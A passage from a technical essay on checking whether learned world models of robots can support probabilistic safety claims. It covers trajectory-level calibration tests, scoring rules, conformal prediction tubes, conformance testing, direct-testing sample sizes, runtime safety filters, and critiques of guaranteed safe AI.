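2. For each rollout, find its largest distance from the centre, measured in units of the spread at that step.
3. Find the value c that 90% of these largest distances stay below.
4. At each step, let the band run from c spreads below the centre to c spreads above it.

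A 90% band for whole trajectories is built to contain 90% of the model's own paths from start to finish. The check tests whether 90% of real episodes also stay inside it throughout. A cruder band uses a 99.9% interval at each step of a 100-step rollout. If those intervals are correct, at least 90% of paths stay inside the band however the steps depend on each other, but the band can be much wider than necessary.

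*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) also aims for a region that covers the entire future path, and points out that average coverage doesn't show how coverage varies between situations. A region that contains the path in 90% of episodes overall may contain it in 97% at night and 70% during the morning shift. Even a region with the right coverage in each situation can miss a fault, because a simulated robot could zigzag inside it as no real robot does.

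### Calibration of the trajectory score

If the safety claim is about collisions, the most useful number to check is the robot's closest approach to a person. The check works as follows:

1. Take a recorded episode and run 99 rollouts from its starting state under the same policy.
2. Compute the closest approach in the recording and in each rollout.
3. Find the recording's rank among the 100 values, breaking ties at random.
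4. Repeat for every recorded episode and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the model is right, every rank is equally likely, so the histogram of ranks can be read like a PIT histogram. Too many low ranks are the dangerous case, because they mean real robots come closer to people than the model predicts.

Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) explain in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* that any function that turns a trajectory into one number gives a valid check of this kind. They call this a pre-rank function and recommend simple ones whose histograms are easy to interpret. In one simulation, each of 10,000 outcomes was a list of ten correlated values, and each forecast had 20 samples with a deliberate fault in the mean, the variance or the correlation. A measure of roughness, based on the squared differences between neighbouring values divided by the overall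 variance, detected the wrong correlations and was insensitive to the other two faults. A function based on the energy score, which is meant to capture everything at once, gave nearly the same histogram for almost every fault.

Measuring roughness would quickly reveal flaws in some of the rollout methods described earlier. For example, mixing one-step and two-step predictions of a random walk gives an average squared change of 3 per step instead of the correct 1, and a single 100-step recording is enough to show the difference.

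For the hidden-drift example, a natural score is the cart's displacement after 100 steps. Its mean square is 1,000 in reality, but the model predicts 109. Twenty episodes are plenty to reveal this gap, and five would usually be enough. Among 20 real carts, about ten end outside the model's 95% interval, whereas about one would if the model were correct. Displacement reveals the error in fewer episodes than the correlation between neighbouring steps does, because it adds up the weak correlations at all lags.

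A rare yes-or-no event, such as a collision, makes a poor score. If neither the recording nor any of its rollouts contains a collision, all 100 values are tied, and breaking the ties at random produces an uninformative flat histogram. Allen and colleagues note that testers can leave such cases out. Using the closest approach as the score mostly avoids the problem, since ties are then rare.

Testers often want to check the results after every episode and stop once the results are clear. Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, so Allen and colleagues recommend e-values. Before each episode, the tester assigns a probability to every possible rank. After the episode, the tester multiplies the probability assigned to the observed rank by the number of ranks, then multiplies a running product, which starts at 1, by the result. If the model is calibrated, the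 chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

With 20 rollouts there are 21 possible ranks. A tester who suspects that the cart model is too narrow might assign 25% to each of the two extreme ranks and divide the rest equally among the other 19. An extreme rank multiplies the total by 5.25, and any other rank multiplies it by 0.55. More than half of the real carts end further left or further right than all 20 of their rollouts, so the total typically passes 20 after five or six episodes.

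### Scores for whole trajectories

A rank check covers one feature at a time. Joint scores compare the whole recorded trajectory y with M rollouts x₁, …, x_M. The energy score, already mentioned as a training objective, is

ES = (1/M) Σₘ ‖y − xₘ‖ − (1/2M²) Σₘ Σₖ ‖xₘ − xₖ‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two trajectories treated as long lists of numbers. The variogram score compares pairs of steps i and j:

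VS = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ × ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − average over rollouts of |xᵢ − xⱼ|ᵖ )²

The tester chooses the power p, often 0.5 or 1, and the weights wᵢⱼ, which are usually larger for pairs of steps that are close together. Lower values are better for both scores.

The energy score responds only weakly to errors in the dependence between steps. The average squared distance between two independent trajectories is the sum of the average squared gaps at each step, so it depends only on the marginals. The energy score uses the distance without squaring it, which makes it slightly sensitive to dependence. For example, suppose two steps have standard normal marginals and a correlation of 0.9. A forecast that has the right marginals but treats the steps as independent has an expected energy score only 4% worse than the best possible. Its expected variogram score, with p = 1, is nine times the best possible.

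Ben Bouallègue, Heppelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts*, found this difference in real wind forecasts. They used three months of 21-hour forecasts for seven measuring stations, with 20 scenarios each. Correcting each hour separately made the forecasts reliable for single hours. They then joined the hours into scenarios by a standard method, keeping the ranks that each scenario had before the correction. At high frequencies, the new scenarios fluctuated about twice as much as the real wind.

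A tester who checked only hourly calibration and the energy score would have missed the problem, because the energy score was significantly better than for the uncorrected forecasts. The variogram score with p = 1 was slightly worse, and the forecasts of the day's largest hourly increase, which matters to wind farm operators, were no better. A second method that also used the correlation between past errors in nearby hours improved on the uncorrected forecasts by all these measures.

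The variogram score uses only differences between steps, so it cannot detect a constant bias, as Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*. A model that places the robot half a metre too far left at every step gets the same score as one that places it correctly. They recommend using several scores, including simple ones applied to features of the trajectory. For a safety claim, one such score could be the CRPS of the closest approach.

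A score is hard to interpret on its own because nobody knows the best score a model could achieve. Comparing two models on the same episodes avoids this problem. A tester with only one model can hold out some of its rollouts and score them as if they were real episodes. If the real episodes score clearly worse on average than the held-out rollouts, the model is wrong.

Scoring only the episodes that contained an accident or a near miss rewards a model that predicts disaster every time. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) describes a sound alternative that keeps every episode. To concentrate on approaches closer than one metre, the tester replaces every larger distance with one metre, in both the recordings and the rollouts, and then computes the CRPS as usual. Differences between safe distances no longer affect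 the score, but a model that predicts near misses too often is still penalised.

### Comparing two collections of trajectories

Testers who don't know which feature might be wrong can use a two-sample test to check whether a set of real trajectories and a set of rollouts could have come from the same distribution. One version uses the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between a real and a simulated trajectory, minus both the average distance between two real trajectories and the average distance between two simulated ones. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. To get a p-value, the tester repeatedly shuffles the labels "real" and "simulated" among whole trajectories and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the original sets.

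The same paper on high-impact events shows that half the energy distance equals the amount by which a wrong forecast worsens the expected energy score. The test therefore shares the energy score's weakness at detecting errors in dependence. Tests that use other kernels, which measure distance differently, are sensitive to other features. The choice of coordinates matters just as much. For the carts, the tester has to subtract the starting position from each trajectory first, or the spread of starting positions will hide the missing drift.

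A classifier test trains a network to distinguish real trajectories from simulated ones, then measures its accuracy on trajectories it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy means the network did no better than chance. An accuracy A above 50% puts a lower limit on the total variation distance, because the trajectories the network labels "real" form a path event whose real and modelled probabilities differ by 2A − 1.

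For the cart, even a one-line rule works well for telling real trajectories from the model's. Labelling a trajectory "real" if it ends more than 16.5 units from its start is right 74% of the time, because 60% of real trajectories end that far away, compared with 11% of the model's.

Classifiers can also find differences that don't matter. If the real sensors round positions to the nearest millimetre and the model doesn't, a network could tell real runs from simulated ones with 100% accuracy even if all the model's collision probabilities were correct. The tester therefore needs to find out which differences the network is using. A result near 50% can also be misleading, because a network trained on 20 real episodes may have learned nothing. Two-sample tests are nearly useless for rare events. If collisions occur in 1 real run in 1,000 and never in the model, recognising every collision would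 raise the accuracy only from 50% to 50.05%.

With one long recording instead of many episodes, the tester can compare long-run statistics, such as the time spent in each region, Lyapunov exponents, or the power spectrum, which gives the size of the fluctuations at each frequency. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues saw from the spectrum that their scenarios were too jumpy. These statistics describe typical behaviour, so a model can match them and still be wrong about what follows a particular starting state. Running the model far beyond the required horizon is also worthwhile and needs no new data. If simulated robots drive through walls or slow to a permanent halt, something is wrong.

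### Counting episodes

All these checks can produce false confidence if the tester treats transitions as independent. Twenty carts followed for 100 steps give 2,000 transitions. If these were independent, the standard error of the average change in position would be 0.023, but it is actually 0.071 because each cart keeps its drift. A tester who used the smaller figure would report a nonexistent overall drift to the left or right about half the time.

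The independent unit is normally the episode, so the tester gets a confidence interval by drawing whole episodes at random with replacement, recomputing the result, and repeating this many times. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues did this with days, resampling their 92 days 500 times and keeping all the forecasts for a day together.

Singh's 10,000 rows of robot data, from ten episodes, contain only 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. Even 20 may overstate the number of independent trajectories, since two halves of an episode share anything that stays constant throughout it. The two episodes that Singh first held out gave four trajectories, and with four, the study's exact test cannot give a p-value below 1 in 8.

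The components of a state aren't independent evidence either. Singh found that ensemble disagreement rose and fell with the error in all 45 of the robot's state variables. If the variables were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 35 trillion tries. When Singh instead shuffled whole trajectories, the p-value was 0.04 on unseen episodes and 0.08 on training episodes.

Overlapping windows cause a similar problem. A 1,000-step recording contains 901 windows of 100 steps, but only ten that don't overlap. As *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains, the PIT values of h-step forecasts can depend on each other when they are less than h steps apart, even if the forecasts are calibrated. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the values into h separate series, each containing every h-th value, and testing each series at 1/h of the usual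 significance level. This works for market data with many thousands of observations, but here each series would have only nine or ten values, too few for a useful test at 1/100 of the usual level.

Testers should choose their scores and horizons before seeing the results. Someone who tries 20 independent checks at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and someone who can pick the horizon afterwards can usually find one where the model passes. Singh publicly recorded most decision rules in advance, which also revealed that the first rule mistakenly used the horizon the models were trained on, although the claim under test was about much longer ones. The natural choice is the horizon of the safety claim, with a few shorter ones for diagnosis.

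The test episodes must also be new to the model. In Singh's experiments, the error-to-spread ratio showed no clear difference between training and unseen episodes at one step, but at 100 steps it was about 35% lower on training episodes. In an earlier comparison with only four unseen trajectories, training episodes had looked worse at one step, but this difference disappeared with 20. Developers should hold out whole episodes, because a random split of transitions puts parts of the same episode in both the training and test sets.

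The test software can also contain errors. The released evaluation code for the walking robot gave the model the previous step's action instead of the current one, which raised the one-step error by 55%. To guard against such errors, a tester can generate episodes from the model and run every check on them as if they were recordings. The model should pass, apart from the expected rate of false alarms. The tester can then add a known fault, such as a hidden drift, to see whether the checks detect it with the number of episodes available.

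### Choosing checks for a suspected fault

| Fault | Check that finds it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Something constant is hidden, like the cart's drift | Correlation of errors at many lags; ranks of the displacement | PIT histogram; regression of errors on the state |
| A small error that always pushes the same way, like the false pull | Regression of errors on the state; coverage at long horizons | One-step coverage; ten-step rollouts |
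| Noise that is too small in some situations and too large in others | Regression of squared errors on the state; correlation of squared PIT values | Pooled PIT histogram |
| Extra noise that imitates missing memory | Coverage at short horizons | Coverage at the one horizon where the noise was tuned |
| Right marginals, wrong dependence between steps | Roughness; variogram score; ranks of the score in the safety claim | Coverage at each step; energy score |
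| A constant bias in position | Ranks of the trajectory's average; energy score | Variogram score |
| A fault nobody has thought of | Classifier or kernel test on whole paths | Any single trajectory score |
| A missing rare accident | Ranks of the closest approach, if near misses are also missing; otherwise only many more real episodes | All the checks above, at ordinary sample sizes |

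## From a property proved in the model to a claim about the real system

A model that passes every check on whole trajectories still gives only its own probability of a collision. A safety claim needs the real robot's probability, and one inequality connects the two:

P_real(violation) ≤ P_model(violation) + simulation error + model gap

A violation is any path event that the requirement forbids, such as a collision within the horizon. The simulation error accounts for estimating the probability of a violation from a limited number of rollouts. The model gap is the most by which the model could underestimate the real probability, which is the tolerance in trajectory-level adequacy. If a verifier proves a bound in the model instead of estimating the probability by sampling, the simulation error is zero, but the model gap stays the same.

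### A budget for a 1% target

Suppose the real probability of a violation within 100 steps has to be at most 1%. The engineer could divide this up as follows.

| Term | Allowance | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability in the model | 0.2% | 17 violations in 8,500 rollouts |
| Simulation error | 0.1% | the same 8,500 rollouts, which put the model's probability below 0.3% with 95% confidence |
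| Model gap | 0.7% | a one-step total variation error of at most 0.00007 at every state, or another kind of bound |

The simulation error is the easiest to reduce, since a million rollouts would cut it to about 0.007 percentage points. Better verification helps little, because even a proof that violations never happen in the model would free only 0.3 points for the gap, raising the permitted one-step error from 0.00007 to 0.0001.

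The engineer also has to account for the chance that either bound is wrong. If the bound on the model's probability and the bound on the gap each hold with 95% confidence, we can be only 90% confident that both hold.

### Bounding the error at every step

The coupling bound turns a limit ε on the one-step error into a limit on the model gap, but ε is difficult to justify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple version of the same argument.

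Recorded transitions are rarely enough, since they show only the average error over the states the robot visited. A robot also seldom visits exactly the same state twice, so most visited states have only one outcome to compare with the forecast distribution.

Even unlimited visits to one state would not give a useful bound on the total variation distance between the model's forecast and the real distribution without further assumptions. Suppose the real outcomes always fall on one of a billion randomly placed points, while the model forecasts a smooth density over the same region. The distance is 1, but a few thousand samples from each would almost certainly look alike. An engineer can rule out such cases by assuming that the real distribution is smooth, but then the bound depends on that assumption as well as on the data.

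Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, similarly criticizes existing estimates of model error as conservative and often reliant on a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. In one example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain none of the forklifts that drive through it. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the robot collects data and marking such routes as uncertified in the meantime. The paper is a research agenda and does not offer a working method.

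### Conformance testing

*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) compares whole trajectories instead of one-step distributions. The method runs two systems on the same input, such as the same starting position, and measures the largest distance between their trajectories at any moment. The systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if this distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

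Conformance lets us transfer a safety result from the model to the real system. Let the trajectory score be the closest distance to a forbidden region, counted as negative if the robot enters it. If two trajectories are never more than ε apart, their scores differ by at most ε. The real robot can therefore enter the region only if the model's trajectory comes within ε of it or the two trajectories are more than ε apart at some moment. The trajectories separate this far with probability at most δ, so

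P_real(safe) ≥ P_model(safe by a margin of more than ε) − δ

In the budget, δ replaces the model gap, and the model's violations must include near misses within ε. The same argument works for any requirement whose score changes by no more than the distance between the trajectories, including the "reach", "avoid" and "until" patterns.

To find ε, Qin and colleagues record k pairs of trajectories, sort the k distances and take the one at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. In one test, a simulated car had to pass through a series of 50 target regions under two controllers. With 2,000 pairs and δ at 5%, ε was 0.71. Under the first controller, the car scored at least 0.31 in 95% of runs. The theorem guarantees the second controller a score of at least 0.31 − 0.71 = −0.40 in 90% of runs. This guarantee is useless because a negative score is a violation. The second controller actually scored at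 least 0.11 in about 95% of runs, so it was safe, but the conformance bound was too loose to show that.

A test with two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator had the same problem. The car had to stay within 2.25 units of the lane's centre, and ε was 1.88. Runs started up to 1 unit off centre, and in one run in twenty the starting position alone limited the score to 1.30 or less. Subtracting ε again gives a negative number. The theorem's bounds held in nearly all the test runs, but in both tests they were too loose to establish safety.

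Much of this looseness comes from the noise. Qin and colleagues draw the two trajectories in each pair independently, apart from the shared input, so even two copies of the same random system end up far apart. They prove this with two identical uniform distributions. If both range from 0 to 10, two independent draws are within 1 unit of each other only 19% of the time.

Independent pairing would also make a perfect model of a random walk look very inaccurate. Over 100 steps with noise of variance 1, ε has to be about 31 for 95% of the pairs to stay within ε of each other. If the requirement is to stay within 30 units of the start, no rollout can be safe by a margin of 31, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

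With two simulators, the solution is to use the same random numbers in both, so that identical systems produce identical trajectories and ε is zero. The proof still works however the trajectories are paired, as long as each has the right distribution on its own. But nobody can replay a real floor's bumps in a simulator. An engineer can work backwards from a recording to the noise that would make the model reproduce it, but any model with enough noise can match the recording exactly this way. The engineer therefore still has to check whether the inferred noise has the distribution the model assumes and is independent from step to step, which is the PIT check again.

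Wang and colleagues define conformance by comparing the two systems' probabilities for a set of events, which avoids pairing, so identical systems always conform. Their statistical test covers a family of events at once, such as "reaches the dock within t seconds" for every t. In one case study, they compared lane-keeping controllers based on neural networks with a slower controller that plans by optimisation. Small networks could fail to conform on how long the car took to settle, but large enough ones conformed.

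Qin and colleagues object that two systems can agree on an event's probability while behaving completely differently. This doesn't matter for a safety claim about one named event, but each new requirement needs its own test, whereas a small ε would cover many requirements together. The bigger drawback is that the test needs a lot of data. Under the standard error bound for such curves, showing that the curves agree within 0.7 percentage points at every t would take about 38,000 real episodes, even if the observed curves matched perfectly.

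### A tube around the whole trajectory

Conformal prediction, which is also the source of Qin and colleagues' rule for ε, sets an error margin from recorded errors. Its guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model gets a wide margin. For whole trajectories it works as follows:

1. Take k recorded episodes that the model did not see in training.
2. Predict each trajectory from its starting state, and find the largest error at any step.
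3. Sort the k largest errors, and take the one at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the radius.
4. For a new episode, draw a tube of this radius around the predicted trajectory.

The real trajectory stays inside the tube from start to finish with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) shows that the trajectory leaves the tube exactly when its largest error exceeds the radius. The new episode's largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the k + 1 episodes, so it exceeds the radius with probability at most δ.

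The argument requires the episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, as *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) points out. The tube would therefore cover the carts in the hidden-drift example correctly even if the model did not account for drift at all.

An older method, used in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), calculates a separate radius for each of the T steps and allows each step a failure probability of δ/T. By the union bound, the probability that the error exceeds the radius at one or more steps is then at most δ. This method takes far more data than calibrating on the largest error over the whole trajectory. With δ = 0.7% and T = 100, each step may fail with probability 0.007%, so the method needs at least 14,285 episodes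 to give a finite radius, while the largest-error method needs 142.

A constant radius usually makes the tube wider than necessary at early steps, because prediction errors tend to grow with time and the last steps then determine the radius. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, multiply the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum. They choose the weights that make the tube as small as possible on one set of episodes and set the radius on another, because using the same episodes for both would invalidate the guarantee. In tests on pedestrians' paths and the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet, their regions were much smaller than those from the union bound.

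The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that the engineer might have recorded, so a particular set can give lower coverage. With 142 episodes, there is a 37% chance that the tube contains fewer than 99.3% of future trajectories. To be 95% confident that it contains at least 99.3%, the engineer needs 427 episodes and has to use the largest error among them.

To turn the tube into a safety claim, the engineer finds how often it touches the unsafe region:

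P_real(violation) ≤ P(the tube touches the unsafe region) + δ

However good the model is, the tube has to be wide enough to cover the real system's noise. For the random walk over 100 steps, a tube of constant width that contains 99.3% of trajectories extends about 29 units on either side of the start.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, instead use conformal prediction to put an interval around each of the learned model's one-step predictions, then compute every state the system could reach if each step stays within its interval. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe with the stated probability. They also train the policy to lengthen the horizon over which this check succeeds. In seven control tasks, including drone flight and lane following, their policies had the strongest provable guarantees among the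 methods compared and still earned high rewards.

Reachable sets can grow quickly because the calculation must allow for the noise pushing in the same direction at every step. For the random walk, the noise stays within about 4 units either side at all 100 steps with probability 99.3%. After 100 steps, the reachable set extends about 400 units either side, nearly 14 times as far as the tube. The method suits systems that a controller keeps pulling back towards a target, since the pull also shrinks the set.

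These guarantees apply only to new episodes that resemble the recorded ones. A new policy, a new floor or a busier shift breaks exchangeability, so the engineer has to record more episodes.

### Testing the real system directly

If the engineer has to record hundreds of real episodes anyway, it may be simpler to count the violations in them. If each episode has probability p of a violation, the probability that n independent episodes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 2,995, this is just under 5%. So if 2,995 episodes contain no violation, the engineer can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation per episode is below 0.1%.

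The table gives the number of episodes needed for 95% confidence, depending on how many violations they contain.

| Risk to be shown | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| Below 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

The engineer has to fix the number of episodes in advance, and cannot add more after each violation until the total looks acceptable.

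Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver intervening, from which we could conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The support for that conclusion is weak, because a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car would need to complete three million miles without a failure.

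Direct testing is a much easier way to meet the 1% target than the tube. It takes 299 episodes without a violation. The tube takes 427 episodes for the model gap alone, and the engineer still has to show that the tube rarely touches the unsafe region. If the policy, starting conditions and horizon are fixed, and violations in testing are tolerable, the model adds almost nothing to the claim.

Fitting anything to the test data raises the cost further. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a standard formula for the number of samples that is enough when d quantities are fitted to them:

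N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

Here ε is the permitted risk and β is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. With one fitted quantity, a permitted risk of 0.1% and 95% confidence, N is about 8,000. Smith and colleagues use the formula to limit how far a racing drone's simulated trajectories spread when its starting state changes slightly. They note that the result holds only for the distribution the samples came from. They sampled states uniformly, but a drone in a race may spend much of its time in the few states where the certificate is wrong.

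A model is more useful for questions that are impractical to answer with real tests alone. An engineer with 50 candidate controllers would need nearly 15,000 real episodes in total to test them all to 1%, but could compare them in the model and run real tests only on the best one. Rollouts can also reveal dangerous situations that the engineer can then stage with dummies instead of people. Neither use depends on a bound for the model gap, because real tests support the final claim.

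For very small risks, a model may be the only option. If each episode lasts 100 seconds, showing that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 takes almost a year of continuous driving without a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how fault trees, a standard tool in safety engineering, reduce the testing needed by combining tests of separate parts. Suppose a robot hits a person only if two sensors fail together, and each fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same episode is below 1 in a million. Supporting this figure takes about 3,000 trials of each sensor, compared with 3 million trials if the pair is tested directly.

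The calculation needs so few trials only because it assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If steam from a loading bay blinds both sensors in 1 episode in 10,000, the real risk is at least 100 times the calculated bound. The 3,000 trials would probably contain no such episode.

The model also has to be independent of the policy. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues point out that simulated tests are weaker evidence if the simulator and the system under test are not sufficiently independent. A policy trained on a model's rollouts may have learned to rely on the model's mistakes, and it would then appear very safe when tested in the same model.

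### Correcting the model during operation

A robot in use keeps receiving observations, so it can restart its predictions from the real state. In the false-pull example, restarting every 10 steps would keep the model's spread close to the real spread.

Restarting shortens each prediction, but the safety claim still covers the whole run. A run of 1,000 steps contains 100 windows of 10 steps, so the average risk per window has to be about 0.01% to keep the total risk below 1%. A fresh observation lowers the risk only if the robot can act on it, for example by braking when the new prediction looks dangerous.

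The error of a ten-step prediction becomes known only ten steps later. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) therefore sets the margin for the current prediction from the errors of earlier ones. It assumes that the current error has the same distribution as the earlier errors, which is false when a robot drives onto a wet floor.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a safety filter that corrects itself in this way. Their world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts the next list. A second network, the value function, estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. At each step, the filter does the following:

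1. It measures the distance between the predicted state and the state inferred from the new image.
2. It sets a radius from past errors, and adjusts it so that errors exceed it about 20% of the time. A miss makes the next radius larger, and a success makes it smaller.
3. It searches for the worst value within this radius of the next predicted state.
4. If the worst value is too low, a safer policy takes over.

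Cao and Bansal prove a limit on the fraction of steps at which the error exceeds the radius. With the settings in their simulated robot-arm experiment, the fraction is at most 0.3 + 17/T in at least 95% of episodes, where T is the number of steps. For an episode of 1,000 steps, this limit allows the error to exceed the radius at up to 317 steps, including those just before a collision. The filter can still be wrong at the other steps, because its value function was trained on rollouts from the same model. The result is much weaker than a bound on the probability that the whole run is safe, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

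The method worked well in experiments. In one, a simulated car drove through a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. An ensemble's disagreement stayed low throughout because its members all made the same mistake. The prediction error jumped as soon as the car reached the patch, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit under the competing methods.

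In another simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures when conditions matched the training data. When the researchers altered the model's time step or delayed its images, a filter that treats ensemble disagreement as danger had fewer failures than theirs, but it often stalled the robot, and Cao and Bansal's filter completed the most tasks.

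The evaluation also included 480 runs on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. The arm replayed recorded motions, some of which would have missed the bin, and each filter could intervene. With delayed images, the best competing method rescued half as many of the failing throws as the proposed filter. Each combination of method, condition and type of recording had only 20 replays, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Replays are also an easier test than normal operation, since the original policy never has to recover from an intervention.

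The filter relies on detecting an error before the error causes harm. This works for a patch of slippery floor when there is room to stop, but not for a person who steps out from behind a shelf half a metre away.

### Whether learned models can support guarantees

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can bound the model gap for the systems that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that we can at best hope for guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. In one of Dickson's examples, engineers formally verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but the verification did not cover the hardware or the physics of landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about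 20% of the risk.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a proof relative to a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into studying specific threats directly. The comparison between 427 episodes and 299 supports this view for a fixed policy and a moderate risk, but supports it less for risks too small to measure by testing.

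*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the main reply, which is that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature is vague, but if the limit is right, any proof that relies on it also holds in reality. A world model can apply the same idea to probabilities by giving a set of possible next-state distributions, and the verifier then uses the worst one at every step. If the real distribution is always in the set, the worst-case probability is an upper bound on the real one, and the model gap is zero.

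Such a model can even compensate for missing memory. In the hidden-drift example, suppose the set allows any drift from −0.9 to 0.9 at each step. A constant drift is one of the allowed sequences, so the bound holds for 99.7% of carts even though the model has no memory. But the worst-case probability of straying more than 30 units in 100 steps is almost 100%. That probability is right for a cart with a drift of 0.9, but much too high for a typical one. To get a useful bound, the engineer has to narrow the set by measuring each cart's drift or rejecting badly loaded carts.

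The real distribution also has to be in the set at every step. Even a small chance per step of falling outside adds up over a long run, so this requirement is another form of the uniform per-step bound. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours and verifying safety against each. A set that includes a person running into the robot's path from any direction is probably sound, but the robot might then have to stop whenever anyone is nearby.

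So the disagreement is largely about whether a set can be both wide enough to be right and narrow enough to be useful. The answer depends heavily on the kind of model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model verified against the laws of physics is at level 4. Nearly all the experimental evidence on long rollouts concerns level 1 models.

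Engineers have had error bounds for some simpler models fitted to data. In *Reduced-Order Models*, Ghosh (2026) describes a model of the air temperature in a data centre, built from measurements at about 100 points. The model predicted the effect of changing the cooling, and an error bound calculated in advance determined when the controller could rely on it. Ghosh argues that learned world models have nothing comparable. But these older methods could certify predictions only seconds ahead, and their bounds relied on constants that engineers had to measure again at each site. The example therefore supports both Dickson's point about short periods and the case for guarantees.

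Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that short periods can be enough if the system has a reliable fallback. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one design in which a simple backup controller can take over from a more capable one. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they disagree.

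With this design, engineers can test part of the model gap directly. Suppose the monitor triggers an emergency stop in 1 episode in 100. If 2,995 trial stops in similar conditions all succeed, then failed stops add less than 0.001 percentage points to the total risk per episode, with 95% confidence. The rest of the gap is the chance that the model goes wrong and the monitor reacts too late or not at all. Measuring that requires real episodes in which the model was wrong, which are rare when the model is good.
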